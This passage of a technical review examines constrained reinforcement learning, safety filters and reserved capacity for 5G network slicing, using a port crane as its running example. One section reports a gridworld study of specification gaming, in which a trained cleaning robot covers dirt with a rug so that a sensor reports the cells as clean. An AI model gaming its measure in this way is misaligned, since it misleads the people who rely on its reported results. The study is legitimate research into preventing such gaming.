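A robot can solve this problem easily by tossing a coin at every step, which makes it spend a third of its time in each place. Constrained problems often need this kind of randomness, but maximising a single weighted score never does, because some deterministic policy is always among the best.

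An algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights produces the mixture by switching between bad policies. In the researchers' simulation, the robot stayed in A for a while and then left. Its time in A averaged one third, although no single round was one third. The researchers describe the multiplier as a memory. It grows with the robot's accumulated shortfall of time in an area, until it is large enough to change the robot's behaviour.

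They also prove that if the multipliers keep updating while the system runs, the long-run average meets every limit with probability 1, and the reward is within step × B²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest distance between a single step's value and its limit. This requires, among other conditions, that some policy meets all the limits with room to spare. The guarantee doesn't apply if an operator stops the updates and keeps the last policy. In the crane example, freezing the software in round 3 would have left a policy that lends all the time.

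The operator also has to choose a step size, and a smaller step gives a tighter guarantee but a slower reaction. For the crane, B is 0.99, so a step of 1,000 only guarantees a reward within 490 points of the best, which is too loose to be useful when lending gains 18. A step of about 2 narrows the gap to one point, but each round of lending then raises the multiplier λ by only 0.18, so the software would go on lending for more than 470 rounds before λ rose from 95 to 180.

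The same switching occurs in network slicing. In *Learning to Slice Wi-Fi Networks*, Uslu, Doostnejad and colleagues (2024) simulated an access point that divides 20 MHz among high-throughput, low-latency and best-effort traffic. The first two slices had limits on their averages, and the policy received the current multipliers as an input. In one run, the multipliers spiked in turn, and the policy prioritised first one slice and then the other. Prioritising only one of them would not have met both limits.

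The low-latency limit was 10 ms for the worst packet delay in each window, averaged over the windows. Good windows could offset bad ones, so nine windows with a worst delay of 6 ms would make up for one of 46 ms. The simulated windows lasted 50 ms, but Uslu and colleagues expect windows of minutes or hours in practice. A remote-control service could then spend an hour at low priority and still meet its limit. The researchers also report how often individual windows miss their targets, and their method kept that rate low. The method also lets an operator change a limit within a reasonable range without retraining the policy.

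### OnSlicing: learning on real equipment

Most of this research uses simulations, but *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) used a small network with real radios. Each slice had its own agent, which learned by trial and error to use as few resources as possible. The agent's reward was minus the sum of six quantities: radio capacity in each direction, transport bandwidth, the reserved transport path, processor time and memory.

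The cost in each time slot was

c = 1 − p/P

where p is the performance achieved and P the performance promised, with the ratio held between 0 and 1. A video slice that gets 20 frames a second when the promise is 30 has a cost of 0.33. Each episode represented 24 hours, split into 96 slots of 15 minutes, and the average cost over the episode had to stay at or below 5%. A multiplier enforced this with the update rule above.

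A multiplier can't prevent breaches during learning, because it rises only after a breach. The researchers found that an agent with a fixed penalty could violate the agreement more than 30% of the time while it learned. Their protections included training each agent to imitate a rule-based policy before it went live. When the slices' combined requests exceeded the equipment's capacity, a coordination step adjusted the requests instead of cutting them all in proportion.

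The most important protection was a fallback to the rule-based policy. At the start of each slot, the system added up the day's cost so far, the predicted cost of finishing the day under that policy, and a margin for uncertainty. If the total reached 4.8, which is 5% of 96, the system switched to the rule-based policy for the rest of the day. For example, a cost so far of 3.9, a prediction of 0.6 and a margin of 0.4 would total 4.9 and trigger the switch.

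The testbed had 4G and 5G base stations, a core network, a switch, servers and three smartphones, with the phones and antennas in a shielded cage. It ran three applications:

| Application | Promise |
|---|---|
| Augmented reality: the phone sends pictures, and a server returns the objects it recognises | average round trip of 500 ms |
| High-definition video | average of 30 frames a second |
| Remote control of connected devices | 99.999% reliable radio transmission |

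Traffic followed records from an Italian operator, scaled to what the testbed could carry. Each 15-minute slot took five seconds, so a day of traffic took eight minutes.

Violations averaged 0.06% over the whole learning phase. They averaged 2.94% without the fallback and 0.33% with a fallback that waited until the budget was used up. When the researchers added large random errors to the predictions, violations rose to 1.03% and resource use rose to 52.91%, about as much as the rules alone used. The bad predictions mostly made the system wasteful, which is better than making it violate the agreement.

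The results after training were even better:

| Method | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 20.19% | 0.00% |
| An earlier learning system, adapted for slicing | 23.08% | 15.40% |
| Rule-based policy | 52.18% | 0.00% |
| Solver with approximate equations | 59.04% | 3.13% |

Cutting resource use by 61% without a violation is impressive, but a violation here means that the cumulative cost exceeded the 5% threshold. Having no violations is therefore a good result only to the extent that the threshold and the cost formula are appropriate.

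### What a 5% limit allows

Five per cent of a day's 96 slots is 4.8 slots, or 72 minutes. A slice could deliver nothing for 72 minutes every day, perform perfectly the rest of the time, and still meet the constraint. At 100 commands a second, the crane would lose 432,000 commands in a row, while the full version of the port's clause allowed only ten.

The equations also give the optimiser an incentive to fail at a bad moment. A failed slot counts the same against the limit at any hour, but abandoning a slice frees the most resources when the slice is busiest. If the optimiser uses the budget for an outage, it probably scores highest by having the outage while a ship is unloading. Its inputs include the time, the budget used so far and the limit, so it has the information to plan this.

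The remote-control slice could also fall short of its promised reliability all day and still count as meeting it. If 95% of transmissions succeed, the ratio of achieved to promised performance is 0.95/0.99999, a shortfall of almost exactly 5%, which the constraint allows. The promise allows one failure in 100,000, while a 95% success rate means one in 20, or 5,000 times as many. The crane would lose about five commands every second instead of one every 17 minutes.

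Nothing else in the system rules out either case. The fallback uses the same budget of 4.8, so it activates only when that budget is nearly used up. The coordination step weighs the immediate cost against changes to the requested resources, but does not cap the cost in a single slot. Both cases are calculations from the paper's equations, and Liu and colleagues did not observe either one. Their zero violations are compatible with excellent service or with either of these failures.

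The testbed could hardly have detected the difference for remote control. The busiest slots carried about 500 messages. Losing one of them would reduce reliability to 99.8% and raise the failure rate to 200 times the permitted level, but would add a cost of only 0.2%.

The same formula does little harm in the other two applications. A 5% shortfall in video means 28.5 frames a second instead of 30, which few viewers would notice. For augmented reality, the formula as printed is backwards, since it gives a round trip of 250 ms a penalty of 0.5 and one of 1,000 ms no penalty. The software presumably inverted the ratio. With that correction, a 5% shortfall means 526 ms instead of 500, which is also minor. The formula works poorly for reliability because it measures the huge share of successes, when the promise is to limit the tiny share of failures.

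One fix is to divide the observed failure rate by the permitted one and require this ratio to average at most 1 over each day. Running at 95% then gives a ratio of 5,000 in every slot, and a total outage uses up the day's allowance in less than a second. But the ratio is again hard to learn from, because it is nearly always 0 and occasionally 100,000.

Another repair is to count a slot as failed, with a cost of 1, whenever it misses its target. A day at 95% would then use twenty times the budget. But the optimiser would have no reason to limit the shortfall in a slot that will fail anyway. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, tested a controller with such an all-or-nothing score. One slice had a target of 80 Mbps, but its signal became so weak that 90% of the capacity gave it only 37 Mbps. The controller cut the slice to its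 minimum share, and best-effort traffic rose to 228.6 Mbps, compared with 158.2 Mbps under the best fixed split. The researchers wanted this behaviour, but they note that an agreement that pays for partial delivery would need a different score. Partial delivery can matter to a crane operator, for example, who might still be able to lower a load safely on 37 Mbps.

The port could ask for a separate limit on each kind of cost, since the model allows several constraints for one service. It would still need a rule about consecutive failures, because neither cost depends on the order in which failures occur.

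The E in the formula is another average, taken over runs, so nine perfect days and a tenth with a 12-hour outage also come to 5%. OnSlicing's fallback largely prevents this, because it adds up each day's actual cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues with a similar aim. The method makes the reward infinitely bad once a run has exhausted its budget, so practically every run should stay within it, but the software may still use up the whole budget at once. *inRAN* (2026), another slicing system, uses a constraint based on probability instead of an average cost. It lists satisfying this constraint among its main challenges, especially when the software estimates performance inaccurately.

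### A limit of zero

If 5% is too generous, the operator could set the limit at zero. *SliceFed* (Mohammadi, Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for urgent packets with a 1 ms deadline. The average number of late packets may not exceed zero, so even one late packet breaks the constraint, however many others arrive on time.

The simulation had seven cells with ten users each and three slices: broadband, urgent traffic and machine-type devices such as meters. Each base station trained its own policy, and a server combined the policies at intervals. After training, nearly 100% of urgent packets met the deadline, and the cost stayed close to zero as urgent traffic rose from two to six packets a slot. A rule that divided capacity in proportion to queue lengths missed the deadline for about 40% of packets, because it gave a slice more capacity only after a queue had formed, which is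 often too late when the deadline is 1 ms.

If the limit on late packets is zero, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because the number of late packets can't be negative. If one packet a step is late for the first 1,000 steps of training, the multiplier rises by 10 at the paper's learning rate and stays there. If a few late packets are unavoidable because a signal sometimes fades completely, the multiplier keeps rising throughout training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't apply, since it requires a policy that does better than the limit, and no policy can do better than zero.

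Giving each slice a fixed third of the capacity was highly reliable too, and earned a slightly higher reward than the learned policy. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that the equal split wastes capacity and ignores interference with neighbouring cells, which the learned policy has to limit. But in their published formula, interference depends only on transmit power and the radio channel, neither of which the policy controls. The simulation may have worked differently, but the case for the learned policy over an equal split is weak on the published evidence.

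The other two slices had no service constraint. The queue for machine-type devices stayed near zero, while the broadband queue grew steadily throughout the run. The paper explains that broadband tolerates delay, but if the queue keeps growing, the delay will eventually be too long even for broadband. The machine-type devices did well because of the weights in the reward. With other weights or heavier traffic, their queue might have grown instead, and no multiplier would have risen to limit it.

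### Traffic that training left out

A learned policy meets its average on its training traffic, but other traffic can be very different. Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, tested this with software that puts base stations to sleep to save electricity. In deep sleep, a cell uses 30% of its normal energy and has 35% of its normal capacity. A violation occurs when delay or lost throughput exceeds a threshold. The simulation again had seven cells, with 10 to 25 users each in ordinary traffic and 35 to 60 under stress. In the table, an energy figure of 1 is the normal use of an active cell.

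| Controller | Energy, ordinary | Violations, ordinary | Energy, stress | Violations, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.86 | 0% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Learner without constraints | 0.29 | 83.8% | 0.80 | 99.9% |
| Learner trained only on ordinary traffic | 0.37 | 0.04% | 0.87 | 47.4% |
| Constrained learner trained on both | 0.50 | 0.72% | 0.85 | 0% |
| Simple threshold rule | 0.37 | 0% | 0.86 | 0% |

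Without constraints, the first learner saved energy but had a violation rate of 83.8% in ordinary traffic. Adding constraints reduced that rate to 0.72%. But the constrained learner that had trained only on ordinary traffic broke the agreement nearly half the time under stress. Training on both kinds of traffic solved that problem, but the learner then used about 35% more energy on ordinary days.

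The simple rule, which puts a cell to sleep when its load is low, had no violations in either case and used about a quarter less energy than the constrained learner in ordinary traffic. Kumar points out that the rule switches modes more often, which can make a network unstable. In ordinary traffic, a version with separate thresholds for sleeping and waking switched much less often than the learner, with 0.08% violations, but under stress it saved no energy. In a network this simple, an operator would have little reason to choose the learner.

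### A robot with a rug

AI safety researchers have begun to ask whether constrained learning can also stop software from exploiting a badly chosen measure. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this with a simulated robot that moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's reward depends on that count.

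The robot trained on that reward alone covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then defined a penalty of 1 for each covered patch and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end, and subtracted twice the penalty from the reward. The robot trained with the penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The sensor gave both robots a score of 23.

The paper presents this as constrained learning, but the multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, so it was a fixed penalty. The penalty worked because covering a patch gains one point and loses two, and nothing in the grid can raise that gain. In a mobile network, the gain from breaking a constraint rarely has such a limit. Half of each training batch for the second robot also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, where the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, the robot drifted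 back towards its old results. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the demonstrations. Both robots also trained on a single layout.

Nor did the problem quite disappear. By the paper's own accounts, the second robot picked up three patches and delivered two, which leaves a cost of 1 for the patch it was still carrying. (Gains of two and three patches can't both end in a sensor score of 23 if the robots started from the same layout, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

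The most useful part is a piece of bookkeeping. In this grid, every patch that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands, so

apparent cleaning = real cleaning + cost

If something stops the robot as soon as its cost reaches a cap K, real cleaning can't fall more than K below apparent cleaning in any episode. A limit on the average cost doesn't guarantee this for a particular episode. The equation also holds only if the designer has listed every way to cheat. For the crane, a cost that counted late commands but not deleted ones would let the optimiser delete commands, whatever the limit. A cap also works only if something can stop the software before it takes the next action, which a multiplier cannot do.

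## Checks on every decision before and after it takes effect

A crane that works for nine days and fails on the tenth needs a limit on every decision, and something that can stop a bad decision before it takes effect. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, built such a check for a base station that three slices share. They set two limits on latency:

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T ≤ ε

c_t ≤ ω for every t

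Here c_t is a slice's latency in the t-th 100 ms window. The first limit is cumulative, so low-latency windows can offset high-latency ones. The second is instantaneous and applies to each window separately.

No software can guarantee an instantaneous limit on a radio link. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the cost of a single step is random and may have no upper bound. A stack of containers could obstruct the crane's signal just after the software has divided the blocks. In practice, the software either applies the limit to a prediction or limits the probability of a breach.

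### Predict, then replace

A filter sits between the optimiser and the network and works in four steps:

1. The optimiser proposes an action, such as a division of the resource blocks.
2. A predictor estimates how each service would perform.
3. If every estimate is within its limit, the action takes effect.
4. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action from the permitted set, which contains the actions whose estimates are within the limits. It usually picks the one closest to the proposal.

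*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), an early paper on the method, uses a simple predictor in which the constrained quantity changes linearly with the action. Suppose the optimiser proposes giving the crane's slice 10% of the blocks, the predicted latency is 12 ms, and each extra percentage point would cut it by 0.5 ms. With a limit of 10 ms, the filter raises the share by 2/0.5 = 4 points, to 14%. This takes negligible computation.

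Unlike a multiplier, a filter can prevent the first breach. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods of this kind partly by whether they keep the software safe during training or only afterwards. A filter needs an already trained predictor to work from the first day. The training data must include settings that serve a slice badly, or the predictor won't recognise them. Nagib and colleagues generated such data in simulation by trying many allocations at different traffic levels.

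### SafeSlice

The optimiser in SafeSlice is a learned policy that divides a cell's blocks among virtual reality (VR) games, video and phone calls. Half of its reward rises as the slices use fewer blocks. The other half is a weighted sum, over the slices, of a term that in its usual form is

1 / (1 + exp(k(l − m)))

where l is the slice's latency in the previous window, m is the acceptable latency and k sets the steepness. This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid. With m at 10 ms and k at 1 per millisecond, the term is 0.88 at 8 ms, 0.5 at 10 ms and 0.12 at 12 ms. The policy therefore starts to lose reward before it reaches the limit, which is the purpose of the curve. From about 20 ms upwards the term is practically zero, so a latency of 200 ms scores hardly worse than one of 20 ms.

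The reward is still a penalty, and the penalty is capped. If the slices' weights add up to 1, the policy raises its score by abandoning the VR slice whenever that slice's share of the cell's capacity exceeds its weight. In the paper's traffic, a player receives roughly 50 kB every 14 ms, so two players use 38% of the cell and three use 57%. If each weight were a third, abandoning the slice would raise the score in both cases. The paper doesn't give the weights, but a policy trained on this reward without a filter broke the cumulative limit in all four kinds of test.

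The filter predicts breaches using a model made of many small decision trees. Its inputs are each slice's share of recent traffic, the proposed allocation and the latency in the previous window. If the model predicts a breach, the filter lists the allocations predicted to pass and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared changes in the slices' shares. A small change should keep most of the efficiency that the policy was optimising for.

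Nagib and colleagues trained the policies with a VR limit of 10 ms. They then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar traffic, with the limit either unchanged or tightened to 5 ms. The VR traffic came from recordings of two real games. Compared with the policy without a filter and with a learner that used a multiplier, SafeSlice reduced:

- instantaneous violations by up to 93.24%
- average latency by up to 83.23%
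- resource use by up to 22.13%

These are the best figures from several comparisons. The resource saving must be relative to the learner with the multiplier, because the policy without a filter used the fewest resources. If a rival method broke the limit in 1,000 windows, a 93.24% reduction would still leave about 68 of them.

The learner with the multiplier did well when conditions resembled its training and badly when they changed. SafeSlice did much better under changed conditions, although it had more violations when the limit was tightened than in the other tests. The researchers suggest prediction error as a cause. On test data, the predictor's typical error was 4.42 ms, nearly as large as the 5 ms limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin that covers 95% of them is 7.3 ms. With that margin, the filter could permit only decisions predicted to stay within 2.7 ms under the 10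 ms limit, and it could permit none under the 5 ms limit.

Part of the error may come from the inputs, which include each slice's share of the traffic but not the total. If all three slices double their traffic, only the previous window's latency can show the increase.

However, the researchers also say that SafeSlice performed almost as well as a version with a perfect predictor. If so, better predictions would have prevented few of the remaining violations. These more likely occurred because no allocation could meet the limit in some windows.

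### Players and callers that the check leaves out

SafeSlice's predictor estimates the average latency of a slice's users. If two players have a latency of 3 ms and a third has 23 ms, the average is 9.7 ms, so the filter lets the allocation through even though the third player's latency is more than twice the limit.

The formula allows a limit for every slice, but the experiments set one only for VR. Phone calls need about 0.4% of the cell even with 152 callers, the highest average in the tests. Suppose the policy gives VR 70% of the blocks, video 29% and calls 1%, and the filter decides that VR needs 72%. The filter minimises the sum of squared changes, so it takes one percentage point from each of the other slices, which leaves video with 28% and calls with nothing. The paper doesn't report such a case, but it follows from the formula. A limit for every slice would prevent it, and so would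 measuring each change as a fraction of the slice's share.

Hussain, Gurer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN*, check each latency-sensitive user separately. Learned policies first assign blocks and transmit power. The filter then calculates the data rate that each user needs, which is the highest of three rates:

- enough to clear the user's queue by the deadline
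- enough to bring the queue down to a safe length within one slot of radio time
- enough to send the packets that are already close to their deadlines

If a user would get less than this minimum, the filter moves just enough blocks from broadband to make up the shortfall, up to a cap. The policy that sets the slices' budgets is penalised whenever the filter moves blocks, so it learns to leave enough for urgent traffic in the first place.

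The filter also allows for its own errors. It multiplies the predicted strength of the signal by

1 − s√(2 ln(N/r))

where s is the relative size of the prediction errors, N is the largest number of blocks the user could have and r is the accepted risk. With errors of 10%, 50 blocks and a risk of 1%, the filter counts on only 59% of the predicted signal. With errors of 25%, the result is negative, so the filter counts on no signal at all and no allocation can pass.

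The filter adds a margin to its traffic forecast, large enough to have covered the shortfall in all but a fraction δ of its recent forecasts. If the signal errors follow the assumed bell curve and the margin covers future traffic as often as intended, the probability that a user passes the test and still gets too low a rate is at most r + δ.

In the experiments, at normal load, only this method met both the target for urgent packets and the minimum rate for the worst-served broadband user on average. Its share of urgent packets that missed their deadline was 64% lower than with the best alternative.

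A port would have trouble using the same method for very rare failures. If it splits a risk of 1 in 100,000 equally between signal and traffic, δ is 1 in 200,000, and the filter needs about 200,000 past intervals to set the margin. At ten intervals a second, collecting them takes more than five hours. If the crane had no burst in that time, the margin won't be large enough for one. The guarantee could hold even if the filter failed in every burst, because the probability covers all intervals and most are quiet.

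The test also covers only the data waiting at the start of an interval and the data arriving in its first slot. The same allocation must serve later arrivals until the next test.

### SlicePlanner

SlicePlanner, a system by Al-Chaab and colleagues, filters actions before they take effect and adds a second check afterwards. It changes one network setting at a time. For each possible value, a predictor gives a low estimate of every slice's throughput and a high estimate of its latency. The value passes only if, for every slice, the low estimate is above the minimum throughput and the high estimate is below the latency limit.

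The prediction must also agree with rules that the software derived from past records, such as how bandwidth and throughput rise together. A logic program checks whether the prediction and all the rules can be true at once. A language model then helps choose among the ranked candidates, but it can't send a command that hasn't passed the checks. After the change takes effect, SlicePlanner measures the result. It keeps the new value if a weighted mix of throughput and latency improved and every slice meets its limits. Otherwise it rolls back to the old value.

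In simulation, 26 devices shared a cell for 500 control intervals, and demand rose to 2.5 times its normal level for 50 of those intervals. The latency limit was 10 ms for the urgent slice and 100 ms for broadband. The table gives the share of latency violations.

| Controller | Broadband | Latency-sensitive slice |
|---|---|---|
| Static allocation | 38.2% | 41.5% |
| Rule that reacts to breaches | 22.4% | 28.7% |
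| Prediction alone, with no filter | 16.8% | 19.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| SlicePlanner without the learned rules | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| SlicePlanner without rollback | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Full SlicePlanner | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The full system also had the highest throughput, 53.6 Mbps against 52.7 with reinforcement learning, so the checks apparently did not reduce capacity. The paper's headline reduction of 86% is for broadband in this simulation, and the reduction for the latency-sensitive slice is 84%.

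SlicePlanner's latency limit is nominally a constraint, but the latency-sensitive slice exceeded it in about 34 of the 500 intervals (6.8%). Several features of the design make such violations possible.

The first is prediction error. If the high estimate of latency is, say, the 95th percentile, one permitted value in 20 will exceed it even when the predictor works as intended. Al-Chaab and colleagues don't state the percentile, and list better-calibrated estimates as future work.

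Window averages can also hide a breach or count it more than once. The system averages latency over five intervals, so four at 5 ms and one at 28 ms give 9.6 ms and raise no alarm. A single interval at 40 ms among others at 6 ms keeps the average at 12.8 ms until it drops out of the window, so one bad interval may count as five.

The filter also misses breaches that traffic causes while every setting stays the same, because it checks only changes to settings. SlicePlanner searches for a better value only after detecting a violation or a persistent decline, so some violations occur before the first check.

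If no value passes, SlicePlanner keeps the current setting, which is often the one whose poor performance started the search. Such failures may be common, because the system compares at most five values of one setting, and the three settings in the simulation were transmit power and the bandwidth in each direction. When demand rises to 2.5 times its normal level, perhaps none of the five values is good enough. All 34 violations could have occurred in the 50 intervals of high demand, but the published totals don't show how many did.

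### When nothing passes

In SafeSlice's published algorithm, the filter chooses the nearest permitted allocation, but there is no step for when no allocation is permitted. This probably happened in the tests, because six VR players need about 21,400 bytes per millisecond and the cell can carry only 18,750. If the number of players varied at random around an average of three, as the settings describe, six or more would be present about 8% of the time.

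One possible fallback is to repeat a decision that worked before. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that stores past decisions after which service stayed within tolerable bounds. If a learned risk estimate for a new decision is too high, the filter reuses a stored one. This works as long as conditions are similar, but an allocation that served two players well won't be enough for six.

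*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) specifies a sequence of fallbacks. Its software receives proposals from several control programs, some of which use language models, and has to choose an action every 100 ms. If it can't finish the calculation in time, it uses a standby action, provided it has prepared and checked a new one in that period. Otherwise, it repeats the previous action if that action passes a fresh check, since it may no longer be safe if a user's signal has weakened. The last resort is a conservative baseline, which uses as little transmit power as possible while giving each protected user a guaranteed rate.

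In simulation, the protected users kept their service even when the language models' proposals were badly wrong. Xia and colleagues prove that every action obeys the physical limits and the operator's rules, but the proof assumes there is always a baseline that obeys them. If a protected crane moves behind a steel hull, its guaranteed rate may be impossible at any permitted power. The rules also limit how much power and block shares may change in one step, so a cell with enough capacity for the crane might not be able to reassign it in time. The software also uses interference measured in the previous period as its prediction of the current value.

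### Ten seconds to undo a mistake

A check after the action can catch errors that the predictor missed, but only after the customer has suffered them. On their testbed, with one base station and two commercial 5G devices, Al-Chaab and colleagues waited 10 seconds after each change before judging the result. If a change cuts off the crane, which is sent a command every 10 ms, 1,000 commands are late or lost before SlicePlanner restores the old setting. The port's full clause allows 86 late commands a day and no more than ten in a row, so the operator would be in breach after about a tenth of a second.

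The equipment could reverse a change far sooner, since the base station acknowledged a new division of blocks in less than a millisecond. The delay comes from measuring long enough to tell a real decline from ordinary variation. A total failure is easier to recognise, so the operator could add a faster rule that restores the old setting as soon as five commands in a row are late. At 100 commands a second, that takes 50 ms, which is within the working range of the near-real-time controller. The slower comparison could then deal with smaller declines.

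SlicePlanner's trigger threshold on the testbed was also much too high for a crane. SlicePlanner searched for a new setting when packet loss exceeded 1.5%, which is 1,500 times the 0.001% that the port would accept.

For meters, 10 seconds is too short. Suppose a change disconnects ten of 1,000 meters, and each meter reports every 15 minutes on its own schedule. The chance that none of the ten is due to report during the 10 seconds is 89%. In that case the measurement would look perfect, and SlicePlanner would keep the change. To protect the meters, the operator would have to wait at least one full reporting period or send them test messages right after each change.

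Traffic can also change during the wait. If broadband demand falls just after a harmful change, latency may improve anyway and the software will keep the change. If demand rises, the software may undo a change that was helping. An operator with many similar cells can reduce this problem by applying the change to only some of them and comparing those with the rest.

### What a filter can promise

Yin and colleagues make the strongest claim for a filter, that it keeps a slice within its latency limit at every moment. Their system starts from a safe policy that gives each slice enough blocks to send everything in its queue. A learned policy then tries to use fewer blocks, and the filter keeps the learned policy's choice within a permitted distance of the safe one. That distance changes with past costs and past departures from the safe policy.

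In an emulator fitted to measurements from a real 5G network, the method had no violations, whereas a learner with penalties broke the limits for the three slices in 3.7%, 2.6% and 0.5% of cases. A system with multipliers also stayed within the limits but used 17% to 32% more resources.

The claim depends on the safe policy being possible. When the slices together need more blocks than the cell has, the system cuts them all in proportion, and the safe policy no longer clears the queues. The claim also depends on an assumed formula for latency. As printed, the formula gives a lower latency the further a device is from the mast, although the text describes a cost that rises with distance. If the software used the printed version, it would underestimate the latency of a meter at the edge of the cell. The emulator, like the formula, derives latency from the length of the queue, so the test might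 not have exposed an error in that relationship. The rule for the permitted distance doesn't contain the slices' limits of 30, 50 and 100 ms, so somebody has to choose its two parameters to make those limits hold.

A filter's guarantee holds provided that the predictor is right about the chosen action, it predicts what the contract promises, and at least one action passes the filter.

The experiments mostly suggest that a fallible filter is better than none. SafeSlice had far fewer violations than the same kind of policy without a filter. SlicePlanner without rollback had a violation rate of 11.2% in the latency-sensitive slice, compared with 19.3% for prediction alone. A filter that stops nine out of ten bad actions is well worth having, as long as nobody assumes it stops them all.

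But a filter can block an improvement. Suppose the crane's latency is 14 ms against a limit of 10 ms, and broadband's is 105 ms against a limit of 100 ms. One change would bring the crane down to 8 ms and broadband to 101 ms. SlicePlanner's filter would reject the change because broadband would still exceed its limit, and both services would stay in breach. Software without a filter could have made the change and brought the crane within its limit.

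An optimiser can also exploit the filter's mistakes without anybody intending it. Suppose that 20 settings would all give the crane a latency of 11 ms, and that the predictor's errors are independent and typically 1 ms. Each setting has only a 16% chance of appearing to meet the 10 ms limit, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will, and the optimiser will choose from those that pass. The more settings it can try, the less reliable the filter's average accuracy is as a guide to the actions that reach the network.

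The operator should therefore judge the predictor on the actions the optimiser chose, by recording each prediction and comparing it with the later measurement. For the crane, a few days would provide plenty of comparisons. An alarm that rarely sends anything would provide too few, so it is safer to protect it with a rule that needs no prediction.

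## Fixed allocations and short lists of permitted actions

An operator can protect a service without predicting its performance by setting aside capacity that the optimiser can't reallocate, or by letting the optimiser choose only from a list of settings generated by fixed code.

### Minimum, maximum and dedicated shares

3GPP's standards include a policy called RRMPolicyRatio for setting radio capacity aside. It sets a maximum, a minimum and a dedicated share for a slice or group of slices, each as a percentage of a cell's resources. In the definition ETSI publishes, these percentages divide the slice's resources into parts with different rules. For example, the crane's slice might have a maximum of 25%, a minimum of 8% and a dedicated share of 2%.

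| Part | Calculation | Crane's share | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | dedicated share | 2% | only the crane, even when it sends nothing |
| Prioritised | minimum − dedicated | 6% | the crane first, and other slices while it doesn't need the blocks |
| Shared | maximum − minimum | 17% | any slice, with no guarantee |

The minimum shares in a cell cannot total more than 100%, so the operator can't guarantee the same blocks to two customers. The total of the maximum shares can exceed 100%, because a maximum doesn't guarantee any blocks. If several slices form one group, the minimum applies to the group as a whole, so one slice can presumably still crowd out another.

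A slice has no reserve until somebody sets one. In the machine-readable version of the policy from 3GPP (2020), the maximum starts at 100 and the other two at 0. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports an experiment with those values in which one slice's throughput fell to about 1 Mbps when a second device began to use another slice. Throughput rose when the researchers set the first slice's minimum to 80%, and fell when they lowered it to 40%.

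In *FlyBlind*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested a minimum share on a service much like the crane's. A simulated drone sent its position and video to a ground station, while four devices in another slice each tried to send 20 Mbps. Without a minimum share, position reports arrived as much as 12 seconds late, and the operator's map showed the drone up to 46 metres from its true position. The ordinary link monitor showed no problem because it measured delay in the opposite direction. With a minimum of 20% of the uplink, the delay fell to 58 milliseconds.

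That result required a change to the base station's software, which had not enforced the policy on the uplink. An operator who enters a minimum of 20% should therefore load the neighbouring slices and check that the minimum holds, separately on the uplink and downlink.

### When the signal gets worse

A reserved share guarantees a number of blocks, but the amount of data they carry depends on the signal. In the simulation in *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing*, one block carries between 0.45 and 1.24 Mbps, so the urgent slice's 60 blocks can carry between 27 and 74 Mbps. Its eight devices receive about 42 Mbps of traffic, so a reserve that is ample when the signal is good is much too small when it is bad.

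The cell has 218 blocks for downlink traffic. If the crane were in this cell, a 20 Mbps burst would need 17 blocks with the best signal, or about 8% of the cell. Behind a stack of containers, the same burst could need 45 blocks, or 21%. A minimum of 8% would carry less than 8 Mbps in that position, so the crane's commands could be late even though no other slice had taken anything from it.

The reserve can also shrink because it is a percentage of the cell's blocks. When interference removes blocks from the simulated cell, the slices' minimum quotas fall too. Energy-saving software might have the same effect. If it switched off half of a cell's bandwidth, an 8% reserve would contain half as many blocks, even though nobody had changed the policy. An operator that wants to stop the optimiser from shrinking the reserve also has to limit the changes the optimiser can make to the cell.

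One solution is to recalculate the share whenever the signal changes. The control program in *A QoE-Driven Framework for O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026) converts each slice's target rate into blocks, using the current estimate of how much data a block carries. It serves virtual-reality users first and gives ordinary broadband the rest. But the program sets the minimum, maximum and dedicated shares itself, so it could lower broadband's minimum the next time it makes a decision.

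ETSI's model allows authorised software to change all three percentages, so the operator has to withhold that permission from the optimiser. A small separate program could adjust the crane's minimum between 8% and 21% as the crane's signal changes, with no authority to go below 8%. The model also provides for a notification when any percentage changes, so the operator can find out at once if anything other than that program has changed one.

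### What idle capacity costs

The crane uses 2 Mbps on average but needs 20 Mbps in a burst, so dedicating its whole reserve would leave 90% of it idle on average. *DORA* (2025) describes a simple fixed split in which urgent traffic gets 40% of the blocks, broadband 40% and machine-type devices 20%. This makes each slice's capacity predictable, but one slice can't use blocks that another leaves idle. A fixed split can therefore hurt the services it is meant to protect, because an urgent slice that needs 50% gets only 40% even when the rest of the cell is empty.

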